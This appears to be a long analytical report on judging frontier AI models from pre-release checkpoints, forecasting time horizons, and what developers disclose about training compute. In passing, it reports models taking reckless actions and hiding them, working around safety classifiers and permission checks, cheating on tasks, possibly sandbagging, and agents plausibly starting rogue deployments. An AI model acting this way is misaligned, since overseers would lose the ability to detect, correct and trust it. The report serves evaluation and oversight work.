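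Changes in bad behaviour across checkpoints are harder to interpret. *claude mythos system card preview*, a forum post, quotes Anthropic's account of rare cases in which Mythos Preview took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. In a few cases, earlier versions of the model also seemed to hide their actions. If concealment stops appearing in later checkpoints, training may have removed it, or the model may have become better at concealing. METR raised this worry about GPT-5.6 Sol's successors. METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because it showed that OpenAI could detect such behaviour, and said it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less.

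Detecting rare behaviour also takes a very large sample. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started other agents with such checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At a rate of 0.01%, an evaluator would need about 30,000 completions from each checkpoint to have a 95% chance of seeing one example. Developers can collect that many from internal use, but a checkpoint that existed for a few days in the middle of training may not have been used enough to produce them.

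### Guessing the lineage of Anthropic's unnamed models

When a developer doesn't publish a model's lineage, outsiders may try to infer it. dprkay noticed that two unnamed models on METR's chart, Model 2 and Model 3 Early, each had the same date as a public model. The scores in each pair were only 1.6 to 1.7 AECI points apart, or about three weeks of progress at the recent trend of 29 points a year. dprkay inferred that each pair was two checkpoints of the same pretrained model.

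Three weeks is how long Anthropic's best scores would normally take to rise by 1.6 points, not a measure of training time. Post-training could add that much to one model much faster or slower. The gap is also small enough to be measurement error, and dprkay acknowledges that the error bars are very big.

METR's summary for Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, two days after the date on dprkay's post. It identified Model 3 Early as the Mythos 5.2 snapshot that METR had tested. dprkay seems to have grouped Model 3 with the smaller Opus models, so at least that part of the inference was probably wrong.

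One of the pairs may be wrong too, judging by the figures Kaplan published in December. The unreleased August model scored 1.6 AECI points below Claude Opus 5.5, which matches the gap in dprkay's pairs, but it had a lower pretraining loss. Two checkpoints post-trained from the same base model would have the same pretraining loss, so these two almost certainly came from different base models.

The August model and Fable 5.2 have almost the same loss (0.238 and 0.237). Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so the August model could well be Model 3 Early. The shared date on METR's chart might then be a coincidence, since METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 came one day after the Opus 5.5 system card. This identification is also a guess, based on one matching gap and two similar losses. Anthropic could confirm or refute it by naming each model's parent checkpoint, without disclosing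 compute figures or training methods.

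## Anticipating gains before the final release

Even a complete lineage record covers only the training a model has already had. An evaluator who wants to judge the released version by testing an earlier checkpoint must also estimate what the remaining training will add.

A time horizon test usually takes METR at least one to two weeks, and the developer may keep training the model in the meantime. The roughly 1,000 runs, six per task, could finish in about a day, but tasks and software break, and staff have to check suspicious successes by hand. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best models' horizons would have grown by about 35% in the 47 days between METR's observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 and the model's release.

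Companies use models internally before releasing them, so testing the final version just before release could come too late for risks from internal use. One such risk is a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. After studying the most capable internal models at four companies, METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start one.

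### What a training schedule tells an evaluator

Suppose the developer of the invented model's successor provides a checkpoint from halfway through reinforcement learning. Pretraining took 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the full reinforcement learning stage will take 2.2 × 10^25, so the remaining 1.1 × 10^25 will increase total training compute by 13%. If the time horizon doubles with every fourfold increase in effective compute, as in the earlier example, the remaining training would lengthen it by only about 6%.

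That forecast is probably much too low, because a unit of compute can add far more capability in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Extrapolating from the reinforcement learning stage alone, where compute is about to double, would be better. Scores in this stage tend to rise with the logarithm of compute. If the model scored 46% after a quarter of the planned compute and 52% after half, another doubling should bring it to about 58%. With a checkpoint from a tenth of the way through the stage, the evaluator would have to extrapolate over a tenfold increase in compute, well beyond the doubling over which such forecasts have been reliable.

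The schedule also shows when the developer will lower the learning rate. At a high rate, the parameters keep overshooting good values. As the rate falls, they settle, and the resulting drop in loss usually raises benchmark scores. Some developers lower the rate gradually throughout pretraining, while others hold it steady and cut it near the end. When the cut comes late, a line fitted to earlier checkpoints would miss most of the final improvement.

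A small drop in loss can be equivalent to a large increase in compute. In the worked example for the scaling formula, the old recipe had a loss of 2.20 and an exponent of 0.05. If lowering the learning rate reduced that loss to 2.18, that would be equivalent to training with about 2.3 times as much compute. An evaluator who compared a checkpoint from before the drop with the predecessor's final checkpoint would miss this gain.

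The developer can estimate this effect without finishing the run. It copies the checkpoint, trains the copy briefly while lowering the learning rate, and gives the copy to the evaluator. The main run continues unchanged. The copy still won't show what the remaining text and reinforcement learning will add.

Some entries in a schedule need a new test because there is nothing to extrapolate from. For example, if the developer plans to start training the model on cybersecurity tasks next month, its earlier checkpoints give little idea of how quickly it will learn them.

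### METR's six-month projection

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contains no training schedule. To estimate what OpenAI might have by April 2026, METR extrapolated from past growth in time horizons:

1. It used a hierarchical bootstrap to create many plausible versions of its data. Each version gave a growth rate for OpenAI's past models and a time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
2. In each version, it moved GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon 60 days into the past, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use before the release.
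3. It extended the horizon forward from that earlier date at the version's growth rate.
4. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the results, a value that only 2.5% of the versions exceeded.

The result for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes.

A bootstrap draws a new dataset at random from the old one, so some results appear several times and others not at all. METR's version draws families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task (METR, 2026). Tasks in the same family tend to be hard or easy for the same models, so treating them as independent would make the range of results too narrow.

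Simple arithmetic gives a sense of where the projection came from. Because of the 60-day shift, there were about seven months of growth to project:

| Starting time horizon | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 2h 42m (METR's estimate) | 5h 24m | 9h 5m |
| 5h 50m (top of METR's interval) | 11h 40m | 19h 37m |

The highest figure needs both a high starting point and fast growth. Few bootstrap versions would have both, so METR's 97.5th percentile is lower.

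METR chose the 60-day shift before OpenAI had told it anything about the gap between internal use and release, so OpenAI's information can't have influenced the choice. METR says confidential information it received later made it more confident, but readers can't tell whether the true gap was 20 days or 100.

METR then rounded up to an upper bound of 20 hours, because it thought most reasonable extrapolations would stay below that if trends held. At a four-month doubling time, the extra margin would cover about 70 more days of internal use before release.

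METR considered a 20-hour horizon too short for catastrophic risk through automated AI research or models spreading on their own. Its threshold for automated research was a speedup of more than tenfold. Reviewing and correcting an AI's code in detail probably takes people more than a tenth of the time they would need to write it, at least in some areas, so a tenfold speedup would require the AI to work almost without supervision. METR expected the AI's 80% time horizon to be about four times shorter, or five hours, which would make it too unreliable to work with so little supervision.

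The projection was limited evidence because METR had been making such forecasts for only about eight months and its test suite could barely measure the predicted horizon. A real model with a 13-hour horizon would have been hard to recognise. METR calculated that an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task would have a horizon of about 10 hours on the full suite, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks, and said both figures were biased upwards.

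### How the projection held up

METR had switched to the Time Horizon 1.1 suite by April 2026, so the projection needs converting. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon is 3 hours 57 minutes on the new suite, 37% longer than METR's later estimate of 2 hours 53 minutes on the old one. The same increase would raise the 13-hour projection to about 18 hours and the 20-hour bound to about 27. The conversion is rough because the new suite raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55% but its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by only 11%.

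| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon on the new suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6.6 hours |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | About 6.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early checkpoint) | April 2026 | Probably 16 hours or more |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on the treatment of cheating |

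The figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex date from February, before METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, so they may be slightly off.

Both of those OpenAI models were well below the projection. Claude Opus 4.6 was also below it, though the top of its interval was 66 hours. METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the day it added Mythos Preview to its chart, which suggests that this model may have been close to the converted projection of 18 hours, or above it. That wouldn't make METR's forecast wrong, because it covered only OpenAI's models, but a reader who applied the bound to the whole industry could have been wrong within six months.

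Sol is harder to judge because its result depends on how cheating runs are treated. The projection allowed for models that OpenAI had in April but hadn't released, and a version of Sol may have been one of them, since METR tested it in June. Sol was within the bound by METR's standard method, but far outside it if cheating runs are left out or counted as successes. The projection therefore seems to have held for the models that METR could measure well, but nobody can say whether it held for OpenAI's best internal model.

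METR also estimated faster growth on the new suite, with horizons doubling every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 109 days on the old one. Projecting seven months ahead from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a horizon of about 10 hours with the old suite's figures and 21 hours with the new suite's, so the choice of tasks alone could double a simple forecast.

### Forecasts in terms of time and compute

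METR limited this forecast to six months of development. This fits its view that forecasts should be stated in inputs, such as time or compute, rather than in capability gains. A developer can tell when six months have passed, and it can check a compute limit before it starts training. But the forecast also assumed no exceptional algorithmic breakthroughs or compute growth, and METR did not define "exceptional". With a training schedule, METR could have added a numerical compute limit. For example, the forecast could have expired after six months or when OpenAI began a run with four times the effective compute of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whichever came first.

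A breakthrough is harder to define in advance. A developer could agree to report any new training method whose compute multiplier exceeded, say, 3 in small runs, but some methods show their full value only at large scale. METR said it hoped to use developers' plans in future to assess the chance of a trend break and detect one early.

Knowing that a large scale-up is coming isn't enough to predict how much it will improve performance. ryan_greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments that progress would be very fast in 2025, with time horizons reaching perhaps 8 hours by August, because companies would greatly expand reinforcement learning and train larger models. The companies did both, but there was no very large jump, and GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes.

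### Predicting scores from smaller runs

A developer can also forecast a model's score from smaller models trained with the same recipe. The developer uses the scaling formula to predict the large model's final loss, then plots the small models' benchmark scores against their losses and extends that curve to the predicted loss.

Predicting a model's score from its loss is usually less reliable than predicting the loss itself. Suppose three small models have losses of 2.30, 2.25 and 2.20 and score 26%, 30% and 40% on a test with four options per question. Guessing would give 25%, so the scores have only just begun to rise. At a predicted loss of 2.15, the large model might score 50% or 65%, and three data points are too few to tell which.

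GPT-4 is the best-known success. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* from 2023, the company predicted the model's final loss accurately from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It also predicted results on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. For that forecast, OpenAI related scores directly to compute:

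−mean(log p) = α × C^(−k)

Here p is the chance of solving a problem, C is training compute, and α and k are fitted to the smaller models. Averaging the logarithm of p makes progress visible early, because going from 1 success in 1,000 attempts to 1 in 100 counts as much as going from 1 in 10 to certain success.

For example, suppose the left side is 2.0 for a model trained with 10^22 FLOP, which corresponds to a typical success rate of 14%. If k is 0.1, the left side falls to about 1.0 at 10^25 FLOP, for a success rate of 37%. If k were 0.08 or 0.12, the forecast would be 32% or 42%, respectively.

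The method works only if small models sometimes succeed. If they fail a hacking task every time, the logarithm of their success rate is undefined, so there is nothing to extrapolate. Trends can also reverse. OpenAI's report describes a task called hindsight neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models did worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well.

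The GPT-4 forecasts are also a poor guide to current models, because they were about pretraining. Even a perfect prediction of the loss of o3's base model would have missed most of what made o3 better than GPT-4o. A forecast for a current model needs separate curves for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

Evaluators can predict a model's final score from its own early checkpoints without extrapolating from a smaller network, but the learning rate at each checkpoint affects its score. A curve fitted to checkpoints taken at a high learning rate will usually predict too low a final score. Training a copy of each checkpoint briefly while lowering the learning rate, then fitting the curve to the copies' scores, would give a better prediction.

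### How far recent forecasts were off

Most forecasts from 2025 and 2026 that outsiders can check extrapolate from earlier models rather than from one model's training schedule. Their errors are still a useful caution about how much margin to allow.

| Forecast | Predicted 50% time horizon | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ryan_greenblatt's fast scenario for August 2025 | 8 hours | 2.3 hours (GPT-5) |
| Cotra in January 2026, for the end of 2026 | 24 hours (15 to 40) | About a working week by November |
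| Cotra in March 2026, for the end of 2026 | Over 100 hours | About a working week by November |
| Donahue in April 2026, for Claude Mythos | 16 hours | At the edge of METR's reliable range or beyond it |

In January, Cotra based her forecast on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours and the long-run trend, allowing for somewhat faster progress. Less than two months later, she thought the forecast was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 could sometimes solve 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than 8 hours.

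If a working week means 40 hours, the November result was at the top of Cotra's first range and well below her second guess. She may have overcorrected, although METR's new tasks differ from the ones she was forecasting and the year isn't over.

Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, predicted Mythos's time horizon from a general capability score. The fitted line explained 97.7% of the variation in time horizons across 14 reasoning models, but METR had already measured those models. The predicted horizon for Mythos fell at METR's 16-hour measurement limit, so METR's result can't show how accurate the prediction was.

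### Safety margins for untested training

An evaluator who has to judge a model before training ends needs a margin between the tested score and the level of concern. The margin should cover both measurement error and the gains still to come.

In the earlier example, the successor's time horizon was at most 14 hours and the level of concern was 40 hours. The margin for future gains depends on what the developer has told the evaluator. The multipliers below are illustrative.

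| What the evaluator knows | Allowance for future gains | Highest expected horizon |
|---|---|---|
| This is the final checkpoint | None | 14 hours |
| Reinforcement learning is half done, and its curve is flattening | 1.5× | 21 hours |
| Release is three months away | 1.8× (doubling every 3.6 months) | 25 hours |
| Nothing about the schedule | 4× (six months, doubling every three) | 56 hours |

The same test result supports a low-risk verdict in the first three cases but not in the last, where the evaluator can't rule out enough further training to take the model past 40 hours.

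The margin may also need to be larger to allow for measurement error. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, accounting for people's failed attempts at METR's tasks raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. In the case where release is three months away, a 47% increase would raise the time horizon from 25 hours to 37, just under the level of concern. There is also little direct evidence on how long people need for the hardest tasks, since METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its new suite that take 8 hours or more.

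Even a fourfold allowance could be too small for a checkpoint from early in training. The 3.6-month doubling time describes finished models, and a half-trained model can improve much faster. GPT-4o and o1 had the same pretraining loss, yet o1 scored 15.5 points higher on AECI, which is about a year's progress at Anthropic's rate before late 2025. An evaluator who doesn't know whether the main reinforcement learning stage has happened yet should allow for the full gain from that stage.

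Calculating a margin requires an upper bound on the current model. METR had no such bound for Claude Mythos 5 and instead judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on a small amount of evidence from Anthropic.

METR has since relied more on developers. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a staff interview and answers to a questionnaire, and used its own tests as a supplement. A developer willing to share that much could probably also say which training stages remain and how much compute each will use.

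If the developer won't say, the evaluator can limit how long the verdict applies. At a three-month doubling time, a 14-hour horizon would take about four and a half months to reach 40 hours. If the evaluator allows 60 days for internal use before release, as METR did, it should test again in about two and a half months. That would be too long for a checkpoint from before the main reinforcement learning stage, so the evaluator should make the verdict depend on a new test after that stage.

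## What developers disclose and what outsiders estimate

Developers know how much compute they used to train each model, which checkpoint came from which, and how much training is left. They share different parts of this information with the public, regulators, and outside evaluators who agree to keep it confidential. The public gets the least, although OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish more in late 2026.

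### What the public can see

Bachler (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, an article for the research site Our World in Data, that AI companies should have to publish the training compute of their models. Recent progress has come from both larger training runs and better methods. Progress that depends mostly on compute could slow down, because chip factories, grid connections and power plants take years to build. Better methods don't have this bottleneck, so progress that depends mostly on them could leave governments little time to react.

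Bachler compares this with the Industrial Revolution. Growth from more people working longer hours would have had an obvious limit, whereas growth from better machines could go much further. People at the time needed to know which kind they were seeing, and Bachler thinks we are in the same position with AI.

The proposal is also easy to carry out. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) points out that companies already have their compute figures and could release them the same day, whereas public reporting of security incidents takes time to set up. Ritchie, who co-wrote the Our World in Data article, adds that half of the notable models lack even an outside estimate. The gaps are mostly at the frontier. No company has directly reported the compute of any model on Ritchie's timeline of leading models, and almost none of those from the past year has an estimate.

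Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* (2026) separates reported figures from estimates and gives no value for models that have neither. A reader could therefore conclude from the chart that growth in compute has slowed, when the largest recent models are missing from it.

To separate the effects of compute from those of methods, readers would need a good measure of capability and separate totals for pretraining and reinforcement learning, as well as an overall compute total. Kevin Lacker, commenting on Ritchie's post, objects that companies would count FLOP in different ways. That is a problem for comparing companies, since they might treat synthetic data or reinforcement learning differently. It matters much less for comparing one company's models, as long as the company states its counting rule and keeps to it.

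Other evidence suggests that openness has declined. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Liang and Bommasani, 2025) reports that developers' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training compute is among the subjects companies are least open about. The two averages aren't fully comparable, because the 2025 index has new indicators and includes Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But some companies did publish less. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google was so late with its documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned it.

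Anthropic published a rough compute figure on 4 December 2026, when it released its loss curve. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, adds that Anthropic confirmed that the figure includes post-training.

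The word "most" allows for important exceptions, though. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the claim would still be true if Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26 FLOP. Readers can therefore learn something from the claim about Anthropic's typical model, but perhaps nothing about the models that worry evaluators most.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also publishes how it divides its computing power between different uses. This helps show the company's priorities, but readers can't convert a percentage into a model's training compute without knowing the total computing power and the length of the training run.

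The public learns almost nothing about checkpoints and schedules. System cards mostly cover test results and safeguards. Some, such as Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.1, state whether the results come from the final snapshot, but they don't give the full checkpoint lineage.

### What regulators can ask for

The European Commission can obtain much more. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to send it a compute estimate when a model passes 10^25 FLOP and to keep technical documentation on training compute, training time and energy use.

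The EU's code of practice includes a standard form for this documentation. For each entry, the form lists who may see it: the Commission's AI Office, national authorities, or companies that build products on the model. Only the AI Office and national authorities may see the entries for compute and training time. They receive this information on request, through the AI Office, and must keep it confidential.

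The form also covers a small part of checkpoint lineage. Providers name any earlier model they modified to make the new one and give evidence of the model's identity, such as a hash of its weights. They don't have to report pretraining loss, the checkpoints in between, or the training still to come. A regulator could therefore use the form to check a compute threshold but not to judge whether an early test still applied to the released version.

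OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's whole code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The EU AI Act requires all five companies to document their models whether or not they signed, since the code's documentation form is just one way to meet that duty. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model is in the systemic-risk class, so some Chinese laboratories may not have to document their compute.

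A legal duty to provide information doesn't guarantee that usable information exists. The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, but Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published one that followed the Commission's template. Journalists could notice this because the summary is supposed to be public. Only the regulator could find out that a company's confidential compute records were missing or carelessly kept, and it would have to ask for them.

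California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish their compute figures.

### What evaluators see in confidence

Evaluators have gradually obtained more information from developers. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A few months later, METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan to assess whole companies at regular intervals, partly with information METR would request from them.

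The first such assessment was the Frontier Risk Report for February to March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' raw reasoning. They also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and "trends in the pace of progress".

That last item could include compute figures, or only benchmark scores and staff estimates. Neither METR's executive summary nor its *Progress Report March* (2026) mentions training compute, pretraining loss or training schedules. The progress report does mention information about the models' architecture, which METR used to conclude that none of the models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. The four companies therefore shared some technical details of their models, but the pilot isn't evidence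 that they shared compute figures.

The terms of the pilot also limited what readers could learn:

- A company could leave without METR saying so, at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR reported a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
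- Companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

The third term was an improvement, since METR previously needed company approval for some of its reports. Letting companies leave silently is harder to defend, because readers know that four companies finished the pilot but can't tell whether a fifth started it and left when the questions became uncomfortable. METR also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, so it would have had a reason to omit compute figures even if it had received them.

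METR says it accepted these terms because it depends on good relations with companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and how hard it resisted redactions. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

By October 2026, Anthropic had told METR how much compute it used for each area of training, though it redacted much of the resulting evidence. Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If it does, they could check a compute figure against the company's records.

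The table compares what the main developers disclose. "None known" refers only to current frontier models; Meta, for example, published detailed figures for some of its older ones. The last column covers only what METR has described.

| Developer | Compute: public | Loss: public | Regulators | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Total data centre power; no figures for individual models | 13 models since GPT-3.5 | EU documentation, using the code's form | Internal models; which checkpoint was final; a claim that effective compute was on trend |
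| Anthropic | Most 2026 models below 10^26 FLOP; how it divides its compute | Released models and several unreleased ones | EU documentation, using the code's form | Internal models; training compute by area; pretraining metrics; forecasts for a future model |
| Google DeepMind | None known | None known | EU documentation, using the code's form | Internal models; trends in the pace of progress |
| Meta | None known | None known | EU documentation, in its own format | Internal models; trends in the pace of progress |
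| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | None known | None known | EU documentation, in its own format | Did not appear in METR's pilot |
| Chinese open-weight laboratories | Varies; some publish parameter and token counts | Varies; outsiders can measure it if the base model is public | EU documentation only for some models | METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen without the developers' cooperation |

None of these developers is known to publish training schedules. The closest entry in the table is Anthropic's forecast for a future model, which only METR saw.

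When a Chinese laboratory releases the weights of its base model, anyone can measure the pretraining loss on any text, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer. But outsiders can't tell from the weights how many tokens the developer trained on or how much reinforcement learning it did, and the transparency index found DeepSeek and Alibaba quite opaque overall.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

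When a developer doesn't publish a figure, Epoch AI estimates it in one of three main ways, depending on what else is known about the model.

The most reliable way for outsiders to estimate training compute is usually the 6ND formula, which multiplies six by the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. DeepSeek published both numbers for V3, the base model behind R1. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

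The second method multiplies the number of chips by the length of the run, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed the developer achieved. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining on NVIDIA's H800, which has a peak speed of nearly 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. If DeepSeek achieved between 20% and 60% of that peak, V3's pretraining took between 1.9 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. This range agrees with the first method's estimate.

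The agreement is partly luck. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, where the chip's peak speed is about twice as high. An outsider who applied the same percentages to the 8-bit peak would have estimated 3.8 × 10^24 to 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP. This range excludes the figure from the first method, and its upper end is above the EU's threshold. The estimate depends this much on the assumed precision even though DeepSeek published unusually good information about the model.

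For most closed models, neither the token count nor the length of the training run is public. Epoch AI can then estimate training compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. If a model scores about the same as one that was released around the same time and took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, its compute was perhaps similar.

This third method assumes that the two developers trained their models equally efficiently. If the developer whose compute is being estimated was five times as efficient as the other, the estimate will be five times too high. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says that outsiders have generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This would make sense if Anthropic's training methods are more efficient than outsiders assumed.

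An evaluator also can't use a benchmark-based estimate to check whether a model scored as well as its compute should have allowed. If the model deliberately underperformed, its low scores would produce a low compute estimate, and the two would appear to match. To detect sandbagging, the evaluator needs an estimate from one of the first two methods or a figure from the developer.

Bachler reports that Epoch AI's indirect estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. Suppose an outsider estimated that the invented model's successor used 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, with an error of up to 30-fold in either direction. The true figure could be anywhere from 2.4 × 10^24 to 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP, so the outsider couldn't tell whether the model was above the EU's threshold. If the error were at most twofold, the model would clearly be above it.

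### Estimates from chips and spending

Epoch AI also estimates how much computing power each developer has in total. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes the main inputs: companies' statements about their power capacity, financial filings, analysts' estimates and Epoch AI's own analysis of large data centres. The estimates are in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

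OpenAI's computing capacity is among the easier to estimate because the company disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts that figure to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. Anthropic had less at the end of 2025, though probably still over a million. The totals for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are less clear because both labs share computing power with the rest of their parent companies.

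Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that these totals include research and the computation used to answer customers, as well as training. They therefore set only a loose upper limit on the compute used in a training run. A million H100s running at 40% of peak speed for 90 days would perform about 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which is about 3% of that.

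A developer's total spending also reveals little about the cost of its largest training run. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour to rent, a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% of peak speed would cost about $170 million, or less than 2% of the quarter's spending. An outsider who knew only the quarterly total would have little idea whether the largest run cost $100 million or $2 billion.

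A developer's total computing power is more useful for spotting a change. If that total only doubled in a year but the developer claimed that its largest training run had grown tenfold, the claim would mean that it had devoted a much larger share of its chips to that run, which an evaluator could ask about.

### What disclosure costs a developer

When OpenAI published its loss figures, Pachocki wrote that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI made a real sacrifice by publishing them, and thanked it for doing so. The figures show that OpenAI's pretraining improved sharply in 2026, but not how OpenAI trains its models. A competitor that had stopped investing in larger base models might reconsider.

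If a developer discloses that a strong model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, competitors learn that methods much better than their own may exist, although they still have to find them. They would learn more from a more detailed disclosure, such as the split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, which would show where the developer thinks the best returns are.

IT之家 reports that McCandlish accepted that publishing Anthropic's compute would hurt the company competitively, but thought the issue had become too important to keep the information secret. Anthropic may also have benefited, because it believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and a low compute figure supports that claim to investors shortly before a stock market listing. Its decision to publish is therefore weak evidence of how much disclosure would hurt a less efficient company.

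Even this vague figure was very useful, because it showed that many outside estimates had been too high and that some leading models were below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish argues that regulation based on that threshold alone can miss capable models, and says the threshold left the Hugging Face incident out of scope. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, and it expects the change would affect it more than most other large developers.

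backslashN draws a gloomier conclusion. Some proposals for international agreements on AI depend on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If a frontier model needs less than 10^26 FLOP, there are far more clusters to monitor, and the proposals may already be out of date. This is bad news, but governments are better off learning it before they sign such an agreement than afterwards.

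The case for publishing a rough training compute total for each model seems strong. Competitors gain little from a single number about a finished model, and without it the public and independent researchers have to rely on estimates that can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. The case for publishing a detailed breakdown or the schedule of a run in progress is weaker, because that information is more commercially valuable and evaluators could get most of the benefit if developers shared it with them privately.

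A company that publishes alone also puts itself at a disadvantage to its competitors, which supports Bachler's view that publication should be compulsory. But voluntary disclosure can spread. On 30 November, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its loss figures, and Kaplan did so four days later, in response to OpenAI. Google, which Mowshowitz also named, isn't known to have followed.

### Ranges, ratios and private checks

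A developer could publish a range for each model's training compute, such as 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Someone who took 3.2 × 10^25 as the best guess would be wrong by at most a factor of 3.2, about a tenth of the error in an outside estimate that is off by a factor of 30. If the ranges begin and end at legal thresholds, readers can also see which laws apply.

Ranges are much less useful for showing trends. With reinforcement learning included, the invented model took 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP and its successor took 9.4 × 10^25. Both are in the same range, so readers given only the range would know only that the second took between a tenth and ten times as much compute as the first.

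The developer could solve that problem by disclosing only a ratio, such as that the successor took three times as much compute as the invented model. An evaluator could then estimate how much the score should have risen. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about loss, saying that how it changes from one model to the next within a family matters more at first than comparisons between companies.

Compute ratios hide training totals less well than they seem to, because they can be chained together. If a developer publishes the ratio of each new model's compute to the previous model's, a single leaked total reveals all the others. The developer should also avoid publishing ratios for both raw and effective compute, since together they reveal the compute multiplier. It could publish the raw ratio and share the effective one only with evaluators.

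Developers could also delay disclosure. Training methods improve quickly, so a competitor would learn less from an exact compute figure a year after a model's release. Researchers could still use the figure to fit long-run trends and correct their earlier estimates, but it would come too late for an evaluator who has to judge a new model this month.

An evaluator with confidential access to a developer's compute figures can publish a conclusion without releasing the figures. METR did this when it said that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. Readers can't check that statement, but it deserves more weight than METR's statement about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because METR had seen Anthropic's figures. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR repeated a claim by OpenAI without having verified it, and readers can't check that either.

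Evaluators could make such conclusions more convincing by agreeing on their form in advance. The report could state whether the evaluator saw the compute records or only a summary, whether the score was in the range predicted from compute, and whether the developer removed anything that affected the answer. The developer would have no veto over these statements. It would also have to give up the right to withdraw silently, so that companies couldn't use withdrawal to hide awkward answers.

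### Audited compute logs

All of these options require the developer's figures to be right. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a system for checking them. The system is meant to verify that companies have moved computing power away from making AI more capable, but the same records could support a training compute figure.

First, the company logs every job on its chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours used, the type of chip and the time, plus details that depend on the kind of work. For a research or training job, these include its owner, its code and datasets, and pointers to any jobs it started.

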